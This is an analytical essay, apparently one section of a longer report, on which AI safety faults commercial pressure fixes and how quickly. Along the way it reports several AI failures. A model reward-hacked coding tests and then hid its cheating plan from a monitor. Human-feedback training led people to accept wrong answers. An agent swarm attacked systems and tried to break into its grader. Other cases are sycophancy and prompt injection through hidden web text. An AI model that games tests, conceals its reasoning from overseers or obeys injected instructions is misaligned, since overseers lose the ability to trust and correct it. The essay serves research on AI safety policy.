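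The opposite danger is circular reasoning. If any benefit that followed a fix can count as the reason for it, every exception can be made to support the claim. Volvo gained a reputation for safety, the scientists at Asilomar avoided legislation by Congress, and Johnson & Johnson got its customers back. A fair test counts only the benefits that decision-makers could expect at the time. By that standard, the Year 2000 repairs support the claim, the Tylenol recall is compatible with it, and Volvo's seat belt counts at least partly against it.

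A proper test would follow a list of warnings, as the Yale study did for drugs, and record for each one when the company knew, when it had a workable fix and when commercial pressure began. Researchers would compare how often companies applied the fix in years with and without pressure, for hazards with equally strong evidence. The claim would have good support if 10 per cent of companies a year acted without pressure and 40 per cent with it, and would be false if the figure was 10 per cent either way. It would also be in doubt if companies were just as quick to protect strangers as to protect customers who could leave. Nobody appears to have run this test across industries.

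For now, the evidence supports only a narrower claim, about companies that earn money from a hazard they know about, have a workable but costly fix, and harm people who are not their customers or who cannot tell what is hurting them. In the documented cases of this kind, the company usually did not use the fix until a court, a regulator, a large customer or a profitable substitute changed what it stood to gain or lose. The claim does not cover new products that need approval before sale, where the maker loses money by waiting, or sudden and visible harm to customers.

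## Which AI safety problems already pay to fix, and which do not?

AI developers have fixed some faults within days and left others for years. Much of the difference comes from whether customers can recognise the fault and whether they are the ones it harms, the same two questions that separated product recalls from pollution.

| | Users easily notice the fault | Users rarely notice it |
|---|---|---|
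| Harm falls mainly on users | extreme flattery | mild flattery, plausible false answers, hidden instructions in web pages |
| Harm falls mainly on others | sexualised images of real people | a model that conceals what it is doing, help with a terrorist attack |

A chatbot that harms a child is harder to classify, because the child uses the product but a parent usually discovers the harm, sometimes only after the child has died.

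### A flattering model withdrawn in five days

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives these dates.

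The fault came from OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, each answer receives several scores, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

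OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before the launch. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Customers' approval therefore helped cause a fault that OpenAI later fixed because customers complained.

OpenAI could easily withdraw the update because the old version was still available. Removing flattery altogether is harder. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Experts told Fortune (2025) that a full solution would need more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

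It is uncertain whether the market will demand those changes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions about matters such as investments and gifts, and some of them talked to an AI model first. The ordinary model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported what the person was already inclined to do. When the model was instructed to flatter more, this gap grew to 59 points. People found the more flattering version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also put the same questions to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more flattery.

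*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) reports more mixed results from repeating 50 widely cited experiments on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, with 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. The newer models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when a user challenged them, but they had become more inclined to praise whatever the user said they liked.

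Both results make sense if competition removes the flattery that annoys people or makes answers wrong but leaves the amount they enjoy. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that models may already be close to that amount. It may still be too much for someone in a mental health crisis, and an experiment on investments and gifts would not detect that harm. Some customers also want more warmth than the developer thinks wise. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less effusive model in August 2025, so many users protested that it brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days.

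### Chatbots and minors

Character.AI lets people talk with AI characters, including cartoon figures, celebrities and supposed therapists. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with one of these characters. His mother sued in October 2024, and the company announced new protections for minors at about the same time. It kept offering minors open-ended conversations for another year. In late October 2025, after more lawsuits, state investigations and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, it said it would end these conversations for users under 18, and it did so in November. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with several families.

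OpenAI acted faster after its first such lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued on 26 August, alleging that ChatGPT had helped him explore methods of suicide and offered to draft a note. OpenAI answered in court that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and had broken its terms of use. A week after the lawsuit, the company announced controls that let parents limit a teenager's account, and released them at the end of September. It had probably begun work on them earlier, so the lawsuit may have affected when OpenAI released the controls more than whether it did.

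That October OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI could evidently measure the hazard once it chose to. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of these people worse, and it may have helped some.

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble those Meta had just settled over teenagers on Instagram.

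### Grok's sexualised images

Grok's image tool mostly harmed people other than its users. Anyone on the social network X could ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted. Users were asking it to undress women by May 2025, and such requests became much more common in late December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The New York Times put the total at 1.8 million over nine days.

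At first xAI answered journalists with an automatic message, "Legacy Media Lies". On 9 January 2026 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for abuse. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and British regulators opened an investigation. On 14 January California's attorney general announced another investigation, and the same day X said it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes. When Reuters reporters tested Grok over the following weeks, it still produced sexualised images for most of their requests.

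The users who asked for these pictures got what they wanted and had no reason to complain. The women and children shown in them could not put pressure on the company by leaving for a competitor. Other companies' image generators already refused such requests, so a fix existed, and most of the eight months from May to January were incentive lag. Since May 2026, an American law has required platforms to remove sexual images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The law gives platforms more reason to remove these images, but victims must first find them.

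### False answers and hidden instructions

Developers have had good commercial reasons to stop models from making things up. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers who had filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and few lawyers will pay for a research tool that might invent cases. In a study that year, 55 per cent of the works that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews did not exist. When Queen and Zou sent the same requests to recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the models rarely invented a reference.

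Other kinds of false answer have persisted. Queen and Zou found that models still made errors on specialised subjects, though less often, and still invented names for software packages. An attacker can publish malicious code under an invented name and wait for programmers to install it. These errors may persist partly because of how developers measure progress. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in 2025 that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 10 per cent chance of being right should still guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, it should guess only when its chance of being right is above 50 per cent. A developer that trains its model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure may therefore fall behind in published rankings, which buyers use to choose between models.

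Hidden instructions are a problem for AI agents, which read web pages and email and then act for the user. A page might contain an order, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's private messages to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the page as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from material to be read. Specialists call this attack prompt injection and were demonstrating it by 2022.

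Companies that sell agents want a solution, since customers won't trust an agent with their bank account if any website can take it over. Developers train models to ignore instructions hidden in web pages, scan pages for them, and make the agent ask before it spends money. Queen and Zou found that models were still vulnerable, though less so than when researchers first published the attacks. This improvement may not be enough, because if one hidden instruction in a hundred works, an attacker who plants a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The delay here comes mainly from the lack of a workable fix, as it did for small websites before encryption became free.

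| | Flattering update | Character.AI and minors | Grok's images | Invented citations | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First documented harm | April 2025 | February 2024 | May 2025 | 2023 | no firm date, demonstrations by 2022 |
| First knowledge inside the company | 27 April 2025 | by October 2024 | by early January 2026 | 2022, as a known weakness | by 2022–23 |
| First feasible fix | at once, old version | already available, no open-ended chat | already available, refusing requests | gradually from 2023 | none that is complete |
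| First commercial pressure | at once | October 2024 | January 2026 | at once | as soon as agents went on sale |
| Fix in general use | 29 April 2025 | November 2025 | January 2026, in part | by 2026, in leading models | not yet |

The gap was five days for the flattering update, 21 months for Character.AI and about three years for invented citations. These gaps are short compared with those for chemicals, partly because a developer can change a model for all its users at once. They also come from faults that became public. Queen and Zou's larger sample shows a similar pattern. Of the 50 published effects, 44 per cent had shrunk to a fifth of their original size or less, and another 34 per cent had weakened. Many of those were failures any user could see, such as miscounting letters, and bigger models might have overcome them without any complaints. Biases in how models judge other models'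 work, which few buyers would notice, were more likely to persist.

### The market case for alignment

Some people who work on AI safety expect commercial incentives to fix much more than flattery. Customers want a model that does what they ask and doesn't embarrass them, so alignment (getting an AI system to act as people intend) is a product feature. Pessimists often speak of an "alignment tax", the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system compared with one that is only useful. Optimists reply that there are also "alignment windfalls", investments that a company expects to help align very powerful future systems and to increase its profits within three to twelve months.

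Their best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people like. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The method also made models safer. Nathan Labenz, who tested an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, found it "totally amoral". It suggested assassinations when asked how to slow down AI, and OpenAI could hardly have sold that version to a bank.

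A broader form of the argument is called "alignment by default market". It holds that companies competing to sell reliable and harmless products will produce aligned AI as a by-product, without new laws, even if ordinary training methods are not enough. Mistakes can be expensive. Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in February 2023 after an advertisement for its chatbot contained a factual error.

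Others want to turn safety into a business, as happened with computer security once break-ins became costly. They argue that a company learns quickly from its customers whether its work is useful, while a charity may spend years on something that only its donors value. Charities can also lose their funding suddenly. The FTX Future Fund had granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects when it collapsed in 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. The makers of Elicit, an AI research assistant, give their own product as an example of safety work that customers will pay for. It breaks research questions into small steps that users can check, which researchers value because their reputations depend on the answers.

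### What buyers cannot see

The usual reply is that customers reward a model for appearing to do what they want. For many faults, this is the same as rewarding it for actually doing what they want, but not for rare or concealed failures. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful in one of every ten million conversations. A business whose staff hold 10,000 conversations a year would expect to see this once in a thousand years, so it has no reason to switch suppliers. If the developer handles a billion conversations a day, its model would cause the harm 100 times a day. The developer could find these cases by searching its records, if the failure leaves a trace.

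Training on people's approval can also make failures harder to see. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to judge whether a model's answers to reading and programming questions were correct. After training with human feedback, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. A customer comparing the two versions would have chosen the one trained with human feedback.

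Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a related problem in March 2025. One of their models had learned to cheat on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote its plan to cheat in its working notes, where a second model could catch it. When the researchers penalised such notes, the model cheated less at first. With further training it went back to cheating but no longer wrote the plan in its notes, so anyone reading them would have thought the cheating had stopped.

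Developers have a reason to avoid a catastrophe even if customers don't demand it, since they and their families would be among the victims. But this incentive works only on people who believe the danger is serious, and a company's leaders would bear a tiny share of the harm to everyone, while they and their shareholders would keep most of the profit from moving quickly. The market argument is strongest for faults that show up in ordinary use, which are also the faults that least need charitable funding.

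### What competition does to safety spending

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, turned part of the market argument into mathematics. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the model gives bad legal advice, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. Both the provider and the agencies can make such accidents rarer by training the model on more safety data. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

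*a* + *b* ÷ *N*^*β*

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* the cost of the accidents that training could prevent, *N* the amount of safety data and *β* a measure of how quickly more data helps. The agency's own data count in full towards *N*, but the provider's count for less because they fit the agency's business less well. An agency that buys data keeps adding them until one more piece would cost more than it saves, which happens at

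*N* = (*β* × *b* × *A* ÷ *λ*)^(1/(1 + *β*))

Here *λ* is the price of a piece of data, and *A* is how much profit the agency loses when its costs rise.

Competition makes *A* larger than it would be if the agencies acted as one. An agency with fewer accidents can offer lower prices and take customers from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry. With five agencies whose services are halfway between unrelated and identical, *A* is 2.3 times as large. If *β* is 1, each agency then reaches about 1.5 times the level of safety that would maximise the industry's joint profit.

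The provider's incentives are weaker. Its safety work helps every agency, but its only reward is the fees it can negotiate. Suppose the agencies pay a flat subscription and the provider captures half of what its model is worth to them. If its data lose value fairly steeply when applied to their business (an exponent of one half in Tsoy's formula), it will collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The agencies fill the gap with their own data, at a higher total cost. Where they collect none, the shortfall can leave the model less safe. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum standard would raise safety spending, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

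The model deals with frequent, minor errors that more data can reduce, and it explicitly excludes catastrophic risk. It also assumes that the firm using the AI pays for accidents and that the provider is not liable, which can be realistic. In February 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about 800 Canadian dollars to a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount, and the order did not apply to the software's maker. But an accident costs the firm nothing if it hurts strangers who never find out. In that case *b* is zero, and the formula gives no safety spending, however strong the competition is.

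### What companies choose to study

Published research gives some idea of where developers put their effort. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. When a paper came from several institutions, they divided credit for it among them. They then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with serious risks from products in use, such as "misinformation", "clinician", "addictive" and "hallucinations".

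Only 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4 per cent) matched. Six dealt with effects on users' behaviour, including flattery and persuasion, and none with addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. The data end a month before OpenAI released the update that made its chatbot flatter users, and a few months before the Raine lawsuit.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product helps the people who may sue it. But the universities did only slightly better, at 6 per cent, and they had no product to protect. They also had little access to records of how people use chatbots, which the companies keep to themselves. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, and it can't count research that companies do and never publish. The 4 per cent is a share of all generative AI research, not of safety research, so it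 doesn't mean that companies ignore safety. Safety and reliability were the subject of 16 per cent of their papers, compared with 12 per cent at the universities.

Most of the companies' safety work was on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to a belief among researchers that future AI could cause a catastrophe. This suggests that profit is not the companies' only reason for studying safety, although the same work also makes models easier to sell.

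### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

DuPont and Meta were eventually sued, and both could afford to pay. But an AI developer might be judgment-proof, like a varnish company that owes more than it is worth. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a disaster, and could remove the risk for $2 billion a year. Suppose also that the courts always order full compensation.

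| Damage if the disaster happens | Expected damage per year | Expected payment by the company per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $500 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $5 trillion | $5 billion | $500 million |
| $50 trillion | $50 billion | $500 million |

For the two smaller disasters, the precaution costs more than the damage it prevents, and the company is right not to buy it. For a disaster of $5 trillion, the precaution would save society $5 billion a year at a cost of $2 billion, but the company would still save only $500 million, so it doesn't buy it. Making the disaster ten times worse doesn't change the company's decision, because bankruptcy limits how much it can lose. A start-up worth $1 billion would have an expected payment of just $1 million a year.

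Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for small accidents that could easily have been disasters, so that a company pays for the large risk while it still can. This works only if there are enough small accidents. If there are a thousand for every $5 trillion disaster, the extra damages would have to be $5 billion per accident, which a large developer could pay. If there are only ten, they would have to be $500 billion per accident, which would bankrupt the company. The scheme would not cover a disaster that came without any warning accidents.

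Character.AI is a small example of what can happen when a company in legal trouble runs short of money. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that it filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. It isn't clear how much lawsuits against the company contributed. People with claims against a bankrupt company generally have to share what is left with its other creditors. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) also warns that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and incomplete, and that a buyer could reverse them.

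The users' private conversations were put up for sale. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that chats from 2.1 million minors were due for auction on 1 December, over the objections of 42 attorneys general. The only publicly named bidder had been formed the day before it was selected. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) says the court had appointed an independent monitor to review the sale.

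### Voluntary safety spending

Developers have sometimes accepted real costs for safety when no lawsuit or rule required it. OpenAI spent about six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023. In 2026 Anthropic first offered its Mythos model only to a small group of partners, so they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had the same tool. Anthropic gave up sales in the meantime, though it probably gained a reputation for caution that helps attract staff and business customers.

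Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon counts against the claim that companies protect outsiders only when it pays. Anthropic wanted assurances that the American military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and it kept to that demand with a $200 million contract at stake. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and The Next Web reported in October 2026 that a federal appeals court had upheld the designation by two votes to one. The dispute also complicates the argument that the market rewards safety, because a very large customer wanted fewer safeguards.

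OpenAI made the best-known promise of voluntary spending. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune in May 2024 that it had never received close to that share and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. By then the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned, and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said other teams would continue the work.

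The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of OpenAI's computing power as of mid-2023 and none of what was added later. OpenAI later said its capacity had grown from about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the 2025 capacity. Even that much computing power could have trained new models or served paying customers, so the safety team had to compete for it with products that brought in money. Outsiders could not hold the company to its promise, because OpenAI published no figures on what the team received.

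A developer that holds back on its own also risks losing customers to rivals that don't, as DuPont would have if it had been the only company to stop making CFCs. That is one reason some heads of AI companies now support proposals to slow development for everyone.

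## What does the gap imply for when to pay for AI safety work?

A charity or government that leaves an AI fault to the market is relying on commercial pressure to arrive before the damage becomes permanent. Waiting for that pressure is safe only if

*W* + *B* < *I*

Here *W* is the time from the first visible harm until commercial pressure makes the developer act. *B* is the time the developer then needs to build and deploy the fix, and *I* is the time from the first visible harm to irreversible harm.

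Suppose the varnish company's solvent would have ruined the local groundwater for good by 1985. The chemist traced the kidney disease to the solvent in 1970, so *I* was 15 years. The lawsuits came 20 years after that discovery and the filters five years later, so the fix came ten years too late.

### Three delays and an 18-month takeoff

Past cases give some values for *W* and *B* together. Of the drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn, half were withdrawn in at least one country within about three years of the first report of harm. Character.AI ended open-ended chats with minors 21 months after a boy's death. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in five days.

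*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives one possible figure for *I*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an 18-month takeoff that begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The irreversible harm is a permanent loss of human control over AI. In the model, a regulator can slow the takeoff by at most a year, because a rival could catch up in about that time.

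| Time from visible harm to fix | Harm visible at the start, 18 months left | The same with a year's slowdown, 30 months left | Harm visible only in month 12, 6 months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | in time | in time | in time |
| 21 months | 3 months late | in time | 15 months late |
| 3 years | 18 months late | 6 months late | 30 months late |

The five days are a poor guide to harder problems, because OpenAI still had the previous version, so *B* was close to zero. The three years are also mostly *W*, since a company doesn't have to invent anything to withdraw a drug. With hidden instructions in web pages, *W* is close to zero because customers want a solution at once, but developers have been looking for one since 2022.

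The table makes waiting look safer than it is, because people could lose control of AI before the takeoff ends. They could also lose control without any visible harm beforehand, in which case *I* would be zero and any delay would be too long.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a shorter estimate, based on a real incident. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the program grading them. The damage was minimal. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's judgment, and people might be able to repair the damage, but by his estimate a fix that took 21 months would come at least nine months too late to prevent it.

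### Years or product generations?

Delays from the drug industry, where a new product takes years, may not apply to AI. AI developers can change a model for all its users at once and release new models every few months. If a delay depends on how many versions a company needs to get something right, it should be shorter when versions come out faster.

That is reasonable for *B*, and also for *I* if the danger depends on how capable the models are. It is wrong for *W* whenever the pressure comes from courts or regulators, who don't work faster when models improve faster. American states sued Meta over alleged harm to teenagers in 2023 and settled in 2026, and prominent European restrictions on chemicals have first taken effect about six years after they were proposed.

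Suppose a lawsuit takes 24 months to put real pressure on a developer, the fix then takes two product generations, and irreversible harm is nine generations away.

| Length of a generation | Fix arrives after | Irreversible harm after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 + 12 = 36 months | 54 months |
| 2 months | 24 + 4 = 28 months | 18 months |

Faster progress brings the fix forward by eight months but the harm forward by three years. In this example, waiting stops being safe once a generation is shorter than about 3.4 months. Delays from customer complaints can be counted in days and development work in generations, but legal pressure has to be counted in years.

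### How Gan's model works

The developer in Gan's model divides its computing power, or compute, among three uses: making models more capable, making them safer, and serving customers. Gan assumes shares of 50, 5 and 45 per cent at full speed, when total compute doubles every six months. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) uses an example with 64 per cent for capability research, 19 per cent for customers and 4 per cent for other research, including safety.

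The danger of catastrophe in any month is

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*K*)

where *h* is the danger of running the current model for a month, *k* the danger of each step up in capability, *v* the speed of those steps and *K* the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *K* halves the danger in every later month. Adding up all the months gives a total *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed Gan sets this probability at 75 per cent, which makes *H* about 1.39.

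Knowledge protects more when bought early because it reduces only the danger still to come. If the developer makes a discovery on the first day that halves this danger, *H* falls to 0.69 and the risk of catastrophe to 50 per cent. If the discovery comes in month 15, when a quarter of the danger has passed, the risk falls only to 58 per cent. If it comes when just a tenth of the danger remains, the risk falls only to 73 per cent.

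Early safety research is also cheaper for customers. The developer has less compute at the start and its models are weaker, so customers lose less when it takes a given share away from them. Gan shows that the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute at any date is proportional to

(*A* ÷ *c*)²

where *A* is the danger still ahead and *c* is how much customers would value a given share of the compute. If *A* has halved and *c* has risen by half, the ratio should be a ninth of what it was. The formula applies as long as safety research stays equally productive and no limit on the shares gets in the way.

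### What front-loading achieves

Gan then compares ways of spending a fixed budget. Over the takeoff, customers may lose services worth 11.5 per cent of what they would have received at full speed, or about two months' worth. Capability research's share stays at 50 per cent throughout.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
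| One change | 25.8% for about a year, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | more than a third at first, falling to 5% by about month 15 | 51.0% |

The twelve-stage rule lowers a starting risk of 25 per cent to 14 per cent. In both cases the total danger *H* falls by nearly half.

Most of the improvement comes from giving safety more compute overall. Raising safety's share to a constant 14.8 per cent lowers the risk by 17 points, and using more of that compute early lowers it by about another 7. The early period still covers most of the takeoff, since the rule with one change keeps safety at a quarter of all compute for the first two-thirds.

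These figures are scenario assumptions, not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose proposals appear in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *How to pace the US frontier*. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are much lower, at 5 to 10 per cent. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Gan got a figure of 8.3 per cent by assuming that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. The model therefore depends on the assumption that safety research works, and if the research doesn't work, spending early achieves nothing.

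Another, less obvious assumption also favours early spending. In the model, the results of safety research depend on its share of compute, so 10 per cent of a small stock produces the same results as 10 per cent of a stock eight times larger. If the part of safety research that uses compute instead improved with the square root of total compute, the growth of compute would no longer be a reason to spend early, though the danger still ahead would be.

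Only one of Gan's two reasons for spending early applies to a charity. That reason is that knowledge protects only what comes after it. The other concerns what the spending takes from an AI company's customers, and a charity that pays researchers takes nothing from them.

Gan mainly asks which use of compute should give way to safety. If customers can immediately use the compute that capability research frees at the end of the takeoff, they lose a lot when that end is delayed, so taking safety compute from customers during the takeoff does less harm. This reverses if capability research takes more than about 64 per cent of compute, because a small cut to it then causes little delay. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. That figure includes free users and some safety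 work, but it suggests that the extra safety compute should come from slowing capability research.

### When learning first is not best

Stronger models may be better research assistants and better subjects for study, so a month of safety research may achieve more later. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, tests whether this makes it worth waiting by asking when the developer should start its one allowed 12-month pause. During the pause, the developer moves all its capability research compute into safety.

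| Productivity of safety research by the end of the takeoff | Early knowledge that still works at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| three times higher | all | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| unchanged | half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| three times higher | half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

In this scenario, more productive research makes waiting best only if early knowledge also loses half its value as models change. The best time to start is then the middle of the takeoff. Waiting until then gains the developer three percentage points, so a funder who misjudges this and starts at once loses little.

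Waiting too long is a more serious mistake. If safety research keeps its usual share of compute and its original productivity, further delay starts to raise the risk in month 16. By then the current model is dangerous to run, and little future danger remains for new knowledge to reduce.

A developer also can't easily make up for lost time. In the model, a developer that puts all of its compute into safety research, twenty times the usual share, learns only 2.7 times as fast. The companion paper also considers a legal limit on risk of about 5 per cent a month for the industry. Without safety knowledge, the danger from running the final AI model would be 57 times that limit, and bringing it down to the limit would take at least 17 months even if the developer did nothing else. In an 18-month takeoff, that leaves at most a month to wait for a lawsuit.

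### The case for waiting

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, so many businesses and habits depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1923 GM could have chosen another additive for petrol, but half a century later refineries and older cars depended on lead. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, doesn't favour early or late action. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can correct later, since their forecasts will often be wrong.

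Early safety work can easily target the wrong systems. Amodei thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Many of the failures that Queen and Zou retested had largely disappeared in newer models. A funder who paid researchers to fix one of those failures may have paid for a fix that larger models would have provided anyway.

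Later work may also be much cheaper. Suppose a year of a researcher's time costs $200,000, so $1 million buys five years of work now. Invested at 7 per cent, the $1 million grows to about $1.225 million in three years. If AI systems can by then do the same work for a tenth of the price, that money will buy about 61 years of work. Any project that can wait three years without loss should wait.

The philosopher Toby Ord weighed these points in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014). The main argument for waiting, which he called nearsightedness, is that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help. But he argued that some work is more valuable early, including setting a field's direction before it becomes hard to change, improving one's own skills and methods, and recruiting people who will do most of their work later. A university programme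 that trains safety researchers is useful even if nobody yet knows which systems they will study.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015), argued more strongly for early work. Nobody knows when a danger will arrive, more people will probably work on it as it gets closer, and each extra person adds less than the one before. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that dangerous AI arrives in two years, after five research groups have worked on safety, and an 80 per cent chance that it arrives in ten years, after 100 have. If one more group is worth a fifth as much as the first group in the early case and a hundredth as much in the late case, then preparing for the early date is worth 0.2 × 1/5 = 0.04, and preparing for the late date is worth 0.8 × 1/100 = 0.008. The next grant should go to preparing for the early date, even though it is less likely, because nobody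 can go back and do that work later.

Once customers or courts demand a fix, developers will spend far more on it than a charity can, so a grant is worth most before then.

### Harm that nobody can reverse

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how irreversibility should affect a decision about land. Suppose a government can build a dam worth $80 million in a valley. The undammed valley is worth either $20 million or $120 million, with equal chances, and in five years scientists will know which. If the government has to decide now, the dam is the better choice, because the undammed valley is worth $70 million on average. If it waits, it can build the dam in the first case and keep the valley in the second, which is worth $100 million on average, minus the cost of the delay. So the government should wait if the delay costs less than $20 million, even if it doesn't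 mind taking risks. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open option value.

A developer that releases a system it can't recall is in the same position as a government that builds a dam. Option value is a reason to delay the release until safety research has shown more about the system, but not to delay the research, which provides the information that makes waiting worthwhile. The government would gain nothing by waiting five years to build the dam if nobody studied the valley in that time.

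Option value does support keeping some money back, because a charity can spend a grant only once and may later learn which systems matter. But research takes time, and a larger budget can't fully make up for a late start. Work that needs five years has to begin five years before anyone needs the result, so a funder who is unsure of that date risks losing the option by waiting. A reserve makes more sense for work that takes months, such as testing a particular model.

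Arrow and Fisher's argument is also a reason to do research that keeps other choices open. Reliable ways to detect a fault, withdraw a model or shut down a group of agents would be useful under many forecasts, whereas a method for repairing one design may become useless when developers change that design.

### If organisations set the pace

The takeoff may last much longer than 18 months. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but only as quickly as people and organisations can change. A new drug still has to go through clinical trials, however quickly AI discovers it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that in some fields the use of AI lags decades behind invention, and that safety concerns are a major reason.

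Their view would make *I* longer. If irreversible harm comes fifteen years after the first visible harm, a fix that takes three years arrives with twelve to spare. But a longer interval doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. Workers in Europe kept breathing asbestos dust during the century between the first clear warning and the full ban.

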